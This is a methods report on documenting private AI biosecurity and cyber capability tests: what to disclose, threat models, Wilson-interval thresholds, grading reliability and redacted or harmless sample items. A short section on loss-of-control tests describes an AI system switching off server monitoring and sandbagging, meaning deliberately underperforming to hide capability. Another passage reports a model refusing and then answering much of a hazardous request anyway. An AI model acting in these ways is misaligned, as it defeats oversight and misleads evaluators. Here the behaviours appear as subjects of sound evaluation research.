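Treating each technique separately resolves part of the disagreement. Asking a model to reason step by step and taking the best of several answers are both common practice, so publishing these methods gives an attacker almost no help. STREAM lets evaluators name an open-source tool instead of describing it. Jailbreaks are riskier to publish, and McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to omit their details if they share them with at least one third party.

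Fine-tuning data is the hardest case. McCaslin and colleagues want a description of the dataset, while the Forum wants the data itself to stay private even from trusted networks. A general description of its size and type might satisfy both, but if the data covers a narrow and dangerous subject, even its type could be revealing. STREAM's solution is a published attestation, in which an independent party that has checked the withheld details vouches for how thorough the elicitation was. The reader then has to trust that party's judgement on a question that experts find difficult.

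### Using a written taxonomy

All these rules depend on someone deciding what counts as hazardous. Two careful people may disagree, and a developer might be tempted to call an embarrassing result dangerous. A taxonomy written in advance makes the decision less arbitrary, because the datasheet's writer has to place the information in an existing category and others can dispute the choice.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, published such a taxonomy for biology with a benchmark of 542 prompts. The benchmark measures whether models refuse dangerous questions and answer harmless ones. Its three sets are graduated by risk:

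- **Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts):** a narrow range of the most dangerous topics. Models should refuse these for everyone except researchers who are testing whether the safeguards work.
- **Biomedical DURC (149 prompts):** legitimate research that people could misuse, known as dual-use research of concern. Models should refuse these for the public but answer verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work.
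- **Related Biology (144 prompts):** ordinary biology and harmless questions close to the boundary. Models should always answer these.

The team first divided each set into themes and each theme into more specific categories. Fifteen experts with PhDs then wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. To help find gaps in coverage, language models scored the approved prompts for detail, creativity, practicality and the skill they implied. The experts wrote more prompts to fill the gaps and reviewed those in the same way.

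SecureBio, the independent biosecurity evaluator where most of the team works, also uses BioTIER to decide what to leave out of its own reports. Under its principles for assessing models, SecureBio redacts or restricts material as an information hazard if it falls within the benchmark's refusal set (the first two sets), or if SecureBio concludes that it is hazardous after consulting academics, civil society and governments. It can also redact protected intellectual property. Developers may not use redactions to hide poor results, and SecureBio says whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions.

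Ten of the harmless set's 24 themes lie close to the boundary, so they show what a writer doesn't need to redact. The three sets roughly match the audiences for a datasheet: Related Biology can be public, Biomedical DURC can go to trusted reviewers, and Catastrophe Avoidance should go only to the few who need it.

The match isn't perfect, because the experts were judging what a model should tell its users, not what an evaluator may publish about a test. A statement that a model is weak on a certain topic may be an attention hazard even if it contains no biology. Marshall and colleagues accept that expert classification is partly subjective and that the taxonomy will need regular review.

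Outsiders also can't fully check how SecureBio applies the rule. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, only AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request the benchmark. SecureBio developed the taxonomy with RAND and other outside organisations, so it doesn't rest on one group's opinion. Several AI companies helped fund the work, but Marshall and colleagues say funders had no role in the taxonomy or the prompts. Other developers have begun to use the benchmark, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a refusal score of 64.6%.

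Marshall and colleagues published their results on one theme of dangerous prompts and named the models, but called the theme only "CA-1", which doesn't reveal its topic. The theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models tested answered every prompt in it. This disclosure is more open than the Forum's tiers, which would limit even an anonymous report of an exploitable model to trusted networks.

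Their repeated tests also show that safeguards can get worse as well as better, which is a problem for publishing a weakness once the developer has fixed it. When the team retested four models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score had risen by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. An evaluator should therefore retest the model just before publishing the details.

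### Inference from combined details

Readers may be able to combine published fields that are harmless on their own to work out something the evaluator withheld. ISED recommends analysing what people could infer from adversarial test results before sharing them, and the same check is worth making for any private test.

Readers can sometimes work out a withheld score by subtraction. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the evaluator publishes that total and the scores for four of the five topics but withholds the fifth as too sensitive. If the four published scores add up to 42 correct answers out of 80, the model must have answered 18 of the remaining 20 correctly. That is 90%, compared with 52.5% across the other topics, so a reader who knows which topic is missing learns that the model is especially capable in it.

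Descriptions can combine in the same way. A cybersecurity test might include an item that is about office printers, was added in March and is based on a flaw the manufacturer hasn't fixed. Many items might match any one of these facts, but all three together could lead an attacker to a particular flaw. The attacker might also find them in separate documents, with the topic in the datasheet, the date in its version history and the state of the repair in a developer's model report.

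The writer therefore has to check the public fields together, along with everything already published about the test. A colleague who hasn't seen the private material can try to reconstruct it from the public documents. If the colleague succeeds, the writer can merge small topics, replace exact dates with years, or withhold a second score so that readers can't calculate the first withheld score by subtraction. The team can't withdraw what readers already have, so later checks have to include it, and a record of past disclosures makes this easier.

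These precautions make the document less useful to honest reviewers. SecureBio reports only overall summary statistics so that developers can't identify particular tasks and train for them. This also makes it harder to infer results on sensitive topics. But it prevents outsiders from using the item-by-item results that Jiang and colleagues recommend for finding faulty questions. The evaluator can give those results to a trusted reviewer and publish only the number of items the reviewer finds faulty.

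## Stating the threat model and what a score would show

Once the team has decided who may see what, it can write the threat field, the part of a datasheet that links the test to a possible harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that measuring a model's capability in isolation isn't enough to assess risk, and that the assessor must also trace how the capability could lead to harm. A benchmark usually covers one step on that path, so the field has to describe the path and show where the test falls on it.

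### What the field contains

Under STREAM, a report must at minimum name the type of actor, the misuse vector (the route to harm) and the AI capability that would help. For full credit, it must also briefly explain why the test is a suitable measure of that capability and note any major limitations.

The sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues also includes the actor's resources. The actor is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a pathogen from the US government's list of the most dangerous agents. Specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for such a group, so a model that gave PhD-level advice on it would be a concern. The test consists of troubleshooting questions. McCaslin and colleagues justify this by citing expert consultants who often call troubleshooting a necessary step. They acknowledge that the questions don't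 include pathogens that people have used as weapons.

Each part affects how a reader interprets the score. The actor determines whether to compare the model with novices or specialists, and the resources determine which obstacles the actor still faces. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes the threat too broadly for its biology knowledge test. The threat field has headings for environment, threat source and capability, but it covers every category of threat actor, three general kinds of assistance and expert-level knowledge of biological hazards. A reader can't tell whether a model that matches a biology student is worrying.

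The explanation of why the test is a fair proxy also has to be specific, because two tests of roughly the same skill can give different impressions of a model's ability. BioLP-bench, for example, tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. Its author compared it with ProtocolQA in a comment on Righetti's *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA, but 7% and 17% on BioLP-bench. Righetti replied that BioLP-bench might simply be harder, since human experts also scored about half as much on it. Either way, saying that a test measures troubleshooting isn't enough to justify using it as a proxy.

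### How much of the threat model to publish

STREAM's requirements seem to conflict with the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, which keep "fully specified" threat models among trusted parties. The Forum doesn't define "fully specified", but it wants evaluators to publish the research question as long as this reveals nothing hazardous about the threat model. A question such as "Can this model help people without laboratory training correct failed procedures?" includes both the actor and the capability.

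STREAM doesn't require much more about the route. For a biological test, McCaslin and colleagues suggest saying whether the concern is a known or a novel pathogen, or whether it is a virus or a bacterium. Developers don't have to publish detailed information about acquiring weapons or carrying out critical parts of an attack, or little-known details about specific pathogens, because McCaslin and colleagues count these as hazardous. A field can satisfy both organisations if it describes the general kind of route and leaves out the agent, the sequence of steps and the methods.

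The table applies this to an invented benchmark of 120 private questions on laboratory troubleshooting, with 90 for routine testing and 30 held out. It contrasts a vague field with a usable one and lists what the builders would share only with trusted reviewers.

| Part | Too vague | Usable public wording (invented) | Trusted reviewers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Malicious users" | One person or a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree | Intelligence about particular groups |
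| Resources | Blank | A small budget, basic equipment and no specialist to ask | Costs and suppliers |
| Route to harm | "Biological misuse" | Trying to reproduce a known biological hazard in a laboratory, where failed procedures are a major obstacle | Agents and sequence of steps |
| Capability | "Biology knowledge" | Working out from a written description why a procedure failed and how to correct it | Procedures where help would matter most |
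| Why the test is a fair proxy | "Experts wrote the questions" | Novices struggle to diagnose failed procedures, and every question asks the model to do so | How groups of questions match steps in the route |
| Where the proxy falls short | Blank | The test doesn't cover obtaining materials, manual skill or a conversation with a novice who describes the problem badly | Dangerous steps that no question covers |

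Some companies already publish this much or more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' safety policies, partly on whether each company published risk models for all its risk areas, with dangerous details redacted. Meta and xAI had the highest score on this criterion, 50%. xAI's policy breaks the design of a biological or chemical weapon with AI into five steps.

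A general description can still draw attention to a danger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that language models can enable people with limited bioscience training to perform at or above expert level. In the impact statement, the team acknowledged that this finding is an attention hazard because it reveals that a barrier is now lower. They published anyway, arguing that withholding it would hide a rapidly changing risk from people working on governance, training and access controls. After such a paper, an attacker learns little new from a datasheet that mentions novices and laboratory advice.

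The two approaches are harder to reconcile when the threat is secret. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) discusses biologists who privately know of possible catastrophic threats. One proposal is for them to train "spotter" models that search transcripts for signs of a particular threat. Companies would then share ways to reduce the risk without disclosing the threat. If a test concerns such a threat, even disclosing the general route may reveal too much, and the test's builders need an outside party to confirm that they have a full threat model.

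A builder could use the same excuse to hide a threat model that is merely weak. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee sign a five-part form for every restriction. The form covers:

- who could misuse the material, how and at what scale
- how plausible and how severe the harm is
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
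- who may receive the material
- when the committee will reconsider

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log lists the type of material withheld, the disclosure level, the review date and the committee members who signed. Outsiders can contest the decision. A datasheet could include the same facts below the threat field.

### The case from software security

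Software engineers have a stronger case for openness. For them, a threat model is a record of what could go wrong with a product and how its design deals with each problem. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) argue in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that makers should publish these records so that customers can check whether the product covers the threats they care about. They cite Apple and Google's COVID exposure notifications, where many objections concerned imagined designs until the companies published an account of the risks. Sharing a threat model under a confidentiality agreement brings some of the same benefits, but not wide public review.

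Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the usual objection to publishing a threat model, which is that it would help attackers. They argue that if it would, the product probably has a real weakness, which the maker should fix instead of hiding. They add that determined attackers can work out how to attack a system without a published model, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's secret nuclear facility at Natanz showed. Their article is a position paper based on experience and examples, and they leave measuring the effects of publishing to later research.

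The argument about public review applies to safety tests too. An outside biologist who reads the invented field might point out that the most likely attacker has more training than the builders assumed. The builders could then add a comparison with graduate students.

The argument about fixing weaknesses doesn't transfer so well. A software company can redesign its product, but an evaluator who describes a route to a biological weapon can't make people immune to the pathogen. Kohnfelder and Shostack say that designers of nuclear weapons and banknotes keep many details secret but believe their designs would be secure without the secrecy. But those designers control the thing they are protecting.

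In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Secrecy does little good when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly with little effort, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. It works better when attackers have few chances to learn from their attempts.

Someone trying to make a biological weapon can't easily test many routes, because each failure takes time and money and may attract the police. A published route could therefore save an attacker a lot of work. But there is little point in hiding that a test covers failed laboratory procedures, because anyone can ask a public chatbot about them.

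Swire also finds that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them and there is no way to inform them without also informing attackers. This describes the people who need to judge a company's safety claims. But those who could act on a specific biological threat, such as health agencies and AI developers, are few enough to contact privately. His model therefore supports publishing the actor, capability, proxy and general route while withholding the detailed route.

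### What a score can rule out or rule in

The threat field should also explain how the test's designer interprets scores. A rule-out threshold is a score below which the evaluator considers a capability of concern absent, and a rule-in threshold is one above which the evaluator considers it present. For full credit under STREAM, a report must give any such thresholds, justify them briefly and state whether the evaluator chose them before or after the test. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to disclose any differences between their interpretation of scores and the designer's.

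Righetti explains ruling out with two questions: is the test clearly easier than the real threat, and does the model clearly fail it? The answer to both has to be yes. He applied them to OpenAI's claim in 2024 that its o1-preview model couldn't meaningfully help novices with hands-on laboratory work, for which the company cited three multiple-choice tests:

- ProtocolQA was easier than coaching a novice, so a clear failure would have been reassuring. But the final model scored 81%, about the same as experts with internet access, who scored 79%.
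- On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, a near-final version scored 69%. OpenAI gave no expert score, so readers couldn't tell whether that was a failure.
- On a DNA cloning test, a near-final version scored 39%, compared with 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. But the questions may have been harder than the cloning some threats require, and other threats involve no cloning at all, so a low score didn't show that the model was unhelpful.

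A low score can also mislead if the model works better with a person than alone. Righetti cites OpenAI results in which GPT-4o raised novices' scores on long biology questions from 20–30% to 50–70%, although the model scored about 0% on its own in a later report. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring between the two reports, but it is still a good reason for the invented field to list conversations with novices among the test's limits.

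Passing an easy test seldom shows that a model has the capability in question, because the model can still fail at the harder parts of the real task. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), Righetti notes that a model may correctly diagnose an expert's laboratory problem, but a layperson wouldn't know what to ask or how to carry out the advice. He suggests that a convincing test would be a controlled trial in which non-experts each get $50,000 and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus, and half of them get AI help. Even then, he expects people to disagree about whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough to justify drastic action.

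A high score can justify precautions without showing that the model has the dangerous capability. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that existing tests don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. Epoch still thinks Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter safeguards, because the tests make the danger plausible.

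Rule-out tests also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk and had clearly overtaken experts. A test with a novice-level threshold is therefore likely to be most useful for smaller or more specialised models.

### Setting the threshold in the invented example

Suppose novices average 30% on the invented benchmark and experts average 40%. The builders set the rule-out threshold at 30%, because novices could probably learn little about troubleshooting from a model that scores lower than they do. But a model's score on 90 questions is only an estimate, so the builders require the whole 95% confidence interval to fall below 30%. The sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues uses a 60% cut-off with no margin for chance.

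One standard method is the Wilson interval. If p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its upper end is:

upper end = [p + z²/(2n) + z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 18 correct answers out of 90, p is 0.20, which gives:

(0.2000 + 0.0213 + 0.0854) ÷ 1.0427 = 0.294

With 18 correct answers, the upper end of the confidence interval is 29.4%, so the result rules the capability out, but one more correct answer raises the upper end to 30.6%, and the result no longer does. A model with 22 correct answers scores just under 25%, which is below the novices, but the result doesn't rule the capability out because the upper end is 34.2%.

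The builders can calculate the cut-off without trying each number. For a threshold t, the highest number of correct answers that still rules the capability out is n × (t − z × √(t(1 − t)/n)), rounded down. Here, 90 × (0.300 − 0.0947) is about 18.5, which rounds down to 18.

The invented datasheet could then state: "We set these rules before testing any model. A score of 18 or lower out of 90 rules out troubleshooting ability at the novice level. A score of 19 or higher doesn't rule it out, so further tests are needed. No score on this test is enough to show that a model has the ability."

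Setting the rule in advance matters because the builders could easily defend a different one. If they had used the experts' 40% as the threshold, 26 correct answers would have been low enough to rule the capability out. A developer whose model got 24 right could therefore rule it out by deciding afterwards that experts were the better comparison.

The builders should also check beforehand whether the test is long enough. A model with a true accuracy of 25%, the rate expected from random guessing on four-option questions, would get 18 or fewer right only about one time in six. A test of this length would therefore usually fail to clear a model that was only guessing. With 900 questions, a model could get up to 243 right, or 27%, and still be below the threshold.

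The calculation treats the novice average as exact and the questions as independent. If several questions concern the same failed experiment, the model will tend to get them all right or all wrong, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. A low total can also hide a strength in one area. In an extreme case, a model could score 18 by correctly answering 14 of the 15 questions on one technique and only 4 of the other 75. The builders could guard against this by setting a separate limit for each group of questions, if the groups are large enough.

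### Cyber and loss-of-control tests

For a cyber test, the route should include the target, the attacker's initial access and how much of the attack the model carries out alone. Stelling and colleagues reproduce a useful example from Meta, in which a model automates an entire attack on a company network that has up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication. The goal is ransom or theft of important intellectual property, at much lower cost than hiring criminals. Meta's example of an enabling capability is solving complex hacking challenges as well as a professional. The scenario doesn't describe the attacker, but a datasheet should. The software engineers' case for openness applies better here than in biology because defenders can often fix the weakness. The builders should still withhold any unfixed flaw.

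In a loss-of-control test, the actor is the AI system itself. Its resources are its tools and permissions, and the route might be switching off the monitoring on a company's servers. The field should state whether the test measures the model's ability to do this or its tendency to do it, because a model may be capable of something it rarely attempts.

Ruling out an ability is also harder, because a model might sandbag, meaning it deliberately performs badly to conceal what it can do. A low score is evidence of inability only if the evaluator has separate reasons to think the model was trying. There are also few agreed thresholds. Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's description of its capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". If the builders can't justify a threshold for such a test, they should state this in the datasheet field and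 explain what further evidence a reader would need.

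## Describing a test whose items stay private

If the threat field is clear, a reader knows what a low score is supposed to rule out. Whether it does rule that out depends on the questions, which the reader can't see, so the next fields of the datasheet have to describe the questions well enough for an outsider to judge them. STREAM's nine criteria on test construction and grading, together with its criterion on example items, cover most of what these fields need.

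### Number, topics and format

McCaslin and colleagues ask for a count of unique items only. If the model acts as an agent, the report should give the number of subtasks or some other indication of size. Repeated runs don't count as extra items. For its 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio ran the model ten times on ABC-Bench, which reduces the effect of luck, but the test still covers only three tasks.

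The item count should also come with the test's version number. SecureBio gives 322 questions for the Virology Capabilities Test, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 279, of which 107 don't need images. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* also uses only the text questions and counts 101. A reader can't tell from these numbers whether the developers had different versions of the test or chose different questions from the same one.

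How an evaluator chooses a subset affects what the score means. McCaslin and colleagues point out that picking unusually hard items may set too high a standard, while narrowing a broad test to the capability of concern can make the test more relevant. If the builders name official subsets, such as "text only, version 2", the datasheet should also list each one's size.

A list of topics with the number of questions in each shows readers which topics count most toward the overall score. *The WMDP Benchmark* includes such a list. The benchmark first had 4,157 questions, and a later version has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Cybersecurity therefore accounts for more than half of the overall score. The list also divides each subject into narrower topics. One chemistry topic has only 19 questions, too few for a reliable score of its own.

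Topic names can be sensitive too. WMDP's builders consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas to cover, and they acknowledge that a public benchmark can't list every area of biology that people could misuse. If a datasheet's topic list is incomplete for this reason, the test's builders should say so, or readers will assume that the list covers the whole test.

Builders can describe the same test at several levels of detail. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is about working with particular pathogens. SecureBio's assessment names the groups these pathogens belong to, while the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* mentions only that biosecurity experts consider them a high priority. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* lists the skills the test requires, such as running diagnostic tests and interpreting results. A list of skills is best for most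 datasheets because it tells readers what the model has to do without drawing attention to a pathogen.

It also helps to describe what the builders left out. According to SecureBio, the Virology Capabilities Test excludes both general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. A reader who knows this won't take a high score as direct evidence that a model knows the hazardous material.

STREAM requires a report to give the answer format and any scoring rule that readers wouldn't expect. Saying that a score measures "accuracy" may not be enough. According to the Beam report, each question in the Virology Capabilities Test has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if its whole answer matches the key. A model that guessed whether each statement was true would get a four-statement question right 1 time in 16 and a ten-statement question right 1 time in 1,024, compared with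 1 time in 4 for an ordinary question with four options. A score of 30% is therefore much further above chance on the Virology Capabilities Test than on an ordinary four-option test.

Test builders can often explain in one sentence how they made the questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* says that ProtocolQA's question writers took published laboratory procedures and changed or removed steps, and that the model has to find what needs correcting. This is enough for a reader to understand the task without seeing a procedure.

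### Writing and checking the answer key

A reader who can't check the answers needs to know who wrote and reviewed them. At minimum, STREAM requires a report to state the qualifications and affiliation of the people who wrote the answer key or grading rubric. If a developer helped create a test that it also uses on its own models, the report must explain the developer's role. For full credit, the report must also say whether anyone checked the key and how the builders dealt with ambiguous questions. In the sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, two microbiologists write the rubric and two others check it independently. The builders then discard the five questions on which the experts disagree.

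*VIALS* (2026), a benchmark on interpreting visual material from the life sciences, describes its question writers well. There were 31, of whom 87% had doctoral-level training and 74% had more than six years of industry research experience. Each passed a qualification test, and they wrote and reviewed questions only in their own fields. A datasheet for a private test could include all of this without identifying anyone. It should also include how many people reviewed each question and how often they disagreed, because experienced writers also make mistakes.

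Mistakes in the key are especially dangerous when a low score is meant to show that a model is safe. On the invented benchmark, a score of 18 out of 90 rules the capability out and a score of 22 doesn't. If the key is wrong on four questions that a model answered correctly, the model could score 18 instead of 22 and pass as safe. An overly strict rubric has the same effect. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of one that rejects a correct answer for being in different units.

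Discarding every disputed question can also leave a test that has a very reliable answer key but measures mainly textbook knowledge. Experts may disagree most about questions that test practical laboratory knowledge, which is hard to write down. The datasheet should therefore give the number of questions discarded for each topic, unless the topics are so small that this would reveal something sensitive.

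### Grading by people or by a model

When a test asks for longer answers, a person or an automated system has to grade them. The table lists STREAM's criteria for each kind of grader.

| | People grade the answers | A model grades the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Minimum: qualifications and affiliation. Full credit: number of graders and how the evaluator recruited them | Minimum: the base model. Full credit: any fine-tuning or other changes |
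| Process | Minimum: summary of the instructions and rubric, and whether graders were blinded. Full credit: graders per answer and how they settled disagreements | Minimum: summary of the instructions and rubric, and how the model judged answers. Full credit: an example prompt, redacted if necessary, and how the evaluator combined repeated grades |
| Reliability | Minimum: whether graders largely agreed. Full credit: a suitable statistic, or a reason for not having one | Minimum: whether the evaluator compared the grades with those of people or another model. Full credit: a statistic and the share of answers compared, or a reason for not checking |

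Test builders can summarise a rubric without giving away the answers. SecureBio's World Class Biology test has 96 free-text questions, and SecureBio explains that graders look for things an answer must contain and things it must not contain. That explanation meets the minimum for disclosure, but a datasheet could also include the average number of points per question and whether one serious error cancels the other points.

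The rate at which graders agree can look better than it is. Suppose two graders each pass 85% of the answers and agree on 90% of them. Even if they graded at random, they would agree on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 of the answers, or 74.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.900 − 0.745) ÷ 0.255, or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Reporting only the 90% raw agreement would have given readers too much confidence in the grades.

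The way graders settle disagreements also affects the score. In the sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, three graders mark each answer and disagree on 23% of the questions. They discuss these for 15 minutes each and exclude the 7% of responses on which they still can't agree. If those are mostly answers to hard questions, excluding them makes the test easier. The builders could check this by calculating the score twice, once with all the excluded answers counted as right and once with all of them counted as wrong.

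Using models as graders can also bias the scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more generously. A developer that grades its model with another from the same family could therefore overstate the model's ability. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, the evaluator takes the median of five grades for each question, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove a consistent bias towards one family.

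Checking the model's grades against those of experts is a better safeguard, if the evaluator uses the right statistic. In another sample answer, three microbiologists regrade 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades have a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the model's. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the grades, so a model that graded every answer two points lower than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them, even though the total would be too low. For a test with a rule-out threshold, the datasheet should also give the average difference between the model's grades and the experts'.

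The datasheet should name the grading model and its version, and include the rubric summary.

### Redacted items, harmless items and statistics

Even with all these fields, a reader may find it hard to picture the test, so STREAM requires at least one item with a sample answer. When the items are hazardous, the builders can publish a redacted item or a harmless one written as an example, and can add statistics about the whole set.

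A redacted item shows readers how much a question demands. McCaslin and colleagues invented an example with almost all the technical content missing. Readers can still see that the answer must have four parts, and notes in the gaps give the length of the missing text, including one passage of about 600 words, so it is clear that the test requires long, detailed answers.

Readers can't tell from a redacted item whether its answer is correct or how specialised it is. A redacted textbook fact looks the same as a redacted trade secret, so heavy redaction can make an ordinary test seem hard. The choice of item can also mislead, because builders will naturally pick a question that stays readable once a few dangerous words are removed, while the questions most relevant to the threat may be dangerous throughout.

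Describing the missing text gives readers more information than blacking it out. SecureBio published one of GPT-5.5's refusals with bracketed notes, such as "[several examples of correct answers]", in place of the sensitive words. Readers can see that the model declined the request and then answered much of it anyway, but they have to trust SecureBio that the hidden answers were correct.

Test builders can publish a harmless item in full so that readers can try it and check the answer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends presenting such examples in a way that makes their low risk clear. To avoid contamination, the builders should either write the item just for publication or remove it from the scored set.

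A harmless example can't show how relevant the test is to the threat, and it may be a poor guide to difficulty. Harmless topics are usually well covered in textbooks and on the web, so a model or a reader may find the example much easier than the real questions. A reader who solves it in a few seconds may conclude that the whole test is easy and that a model with a low score must be very weak. If the builders instead choose an unusually hard example, a reader might excuse a low score because the test seems extremely hard, or be too alarmed by a high one.

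WMDP's builders faced this problem with a whole benchmark because they wanted to publish safer questions in place of hazardous ones. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The team immediately excluded any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects for sensitivity. Finally, the team had the publication assessed for compliance with US export controls, with support from outside lawyers.

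The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions but kept them as a private set, to find out whether the public questions were a fair substitute. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, had similar accuracy on both sets, before and after the team used a technique called unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from it. The team concluded that the public questions were a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

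This 2024 experiment is a useful example for other builders, but the evidence is limited. With 122 questions and a score of about 64%, Zephyr's accuracy on the public biology questions, the 95% margin of error is almost 9 percentage points either way. The comparison also involved only one small model. A stronger model might answer every public question correctly and still score differently from its rivals on the private set. The builders of a new test could repeat the comparison with several models and publish the average score gap between harmless and hazardous questions without revealing any questions.

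Statistics describe the whole test, so a badly chosen example can't distort them. Useful ones include the length of the questions, the number in each format and the share of experts who answered each question correctly. They don't show the content of the questions, and they can make a bad test look hard. If only 10% of experts get a question right, the question may require rare knowledge, or it may be badly worded or have the wrong answer in the key.

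SecureBio combines these methods. It describes the Virology Capabilities Test by size, topics and exclusions, and its public dashboard shows the scores of models from nine companies on its tests. Under its general rules, companies don't receive the answers or other scoring information for private tests it runs for them. People who answered the questions in the study of novices had to agree not to share them. Outsiders can therefore follow the results over time, but only SecureBio and the people it trusts can check the answer key.

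For most private tests, it is best to publish a harmless item along with statistics about the full set. The item shows readers what kind of reasoning the test requires, and the statistics show how unusual that item is within the set. A redacted item is worth adding when the format is complicated or the answers are long.

### How representative the example is

To earn full credit under STREAM, a report must state whether its example is representative of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat. McCaslin and colleagues place their redacted question in the 54th percentile for difficulty and say its level of technical detail is typical.

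Builders who report difficulty as a percentile should explain how they measured it. They could rank the questions by how many experts, novices or models got them wrong, and these rankings may differ. For example, most experts may miss a question because they have forgotten a fact, while a model that has read the relevant paper may answer it easily. The sample answer doesn't give the measure. If the test has an expert baseline, the experts' results are the natural choice, because the ranking then stays the same when new models are released.

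The datasheet needs to state separately how relevant the example question is to the threat, because a question of average difficulty could still come from the least worrying topic in the test. STREAM gives full credit for an unrepresentative example as long as the report explains its limitations, so builders have no reason to exaggerate how representative their example is.

### The fields for the invented example

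The table fills in these fields for the invented benchmark. The sample question is harmless, and the builders wrote it specially for the datasheet.

| Field | Public wording (invented) |
|---|---|
| Items | Version 1.0 has 120 text-only questions, 90 for routine testing and 30 held out. We chose the held-out questions at random within each topic. |
| Topics | Equipment faults (40), measurement errors (32), sample handling (28) and interpreting controls (20). This list is complete. |
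| Format | Four options, one correct. Each question is worth one point, and guessing gives an average of 25%. |
| Difficulty | Of the 90 routine questions, 9 were answered correctly by more than three-quarters of experts, 18 by half to three-quarters, 45 by a quarter to just under half, and 18 by less than a quarter. |
| Writers | Six biologists with doctorates and at least five years of laboratory work. None works for an AI developer. |
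| Answer key | Two other biologists answered each question separately before seeing the key. They worked in their own fields, with reference books and no time limit. We dropped 14 of 134 draft questions because a reviewer disagreed with the key. |
| Grading | Software compares the chosen option with the key. No person or model grades the answers. |

A careful reader of the difficulty field would ask about the last 18 questions, because the experts scored below chance on them. The wrong options may be very tempting, or the answer key may contain mistakes. The builders should have new reviewers check those questions and add the result to the answer-key field.

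The sample question reads:

"A student weighs the same dry metal block five times in ten minutes. The readings are 50.02, 50.05, 50.08, 50.11 and 50.14 grams. What is the most likely cause?"

- **A.** The block is drying out.
- **B.** The balance is drifting because it hasn't warmed up.
- **C.** The student is rounding the readings inconsistently.
- **D.** The block is too heavy for the balance.

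The answer is B, because the readings rise by the same amount each time. Drying would make the block lighter, inconsistent rounding would scatter the readings, and an overloaded balance would normally show an error.

The builders could then add: "Of our 24 experts, 18 answered this question correctly. Only 9 of the 90 routine questions are easier. This question shows the format and the kind of reasoning required, but most questions need more specialised knowledge. Its subject is unrelated to the threat."

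With only 24 experts, the percentile is approximate. The 95% confidence interval for the share who would answer correctly runs from about 55% to 88%. Even at 55%, the question would be harder than at most 27 of the 90 items, so readers can be fairly sure that it is easier than most of the test. The builders could give a better impression of the test by writing several harmless questions, trying them on the experts and publishing the one closest to the median difficulty.

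## Reporting baselines, test conditions and results

The 24 experts' answers show how hard the invented questions are and also provide a baseline for a model's score. The details of this baseline belong in the datasheet, and the model's score and test conditions belong in the score report.

### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline depends mainly on the actor named in the threat field. If the concern is that a model could help untrained people, a novice baseline shows whether the model scores higher than they do. The rule-out threshold on the invented test uses a novice baseline for this reason.

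An expert baseline is better when the model might replace a specialist the attacker would otherwise have to recruit. McCaslin and colleagues expect experts to be the most informative comparison for many chemical and biological tests. But the comparison depends on the experts' specialities. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' sample answers, microbiologists average 71.2% on one group of questions and 58.3% on another, so a model that scored 65% on both would do worse than these experts on the first group and better on the second.

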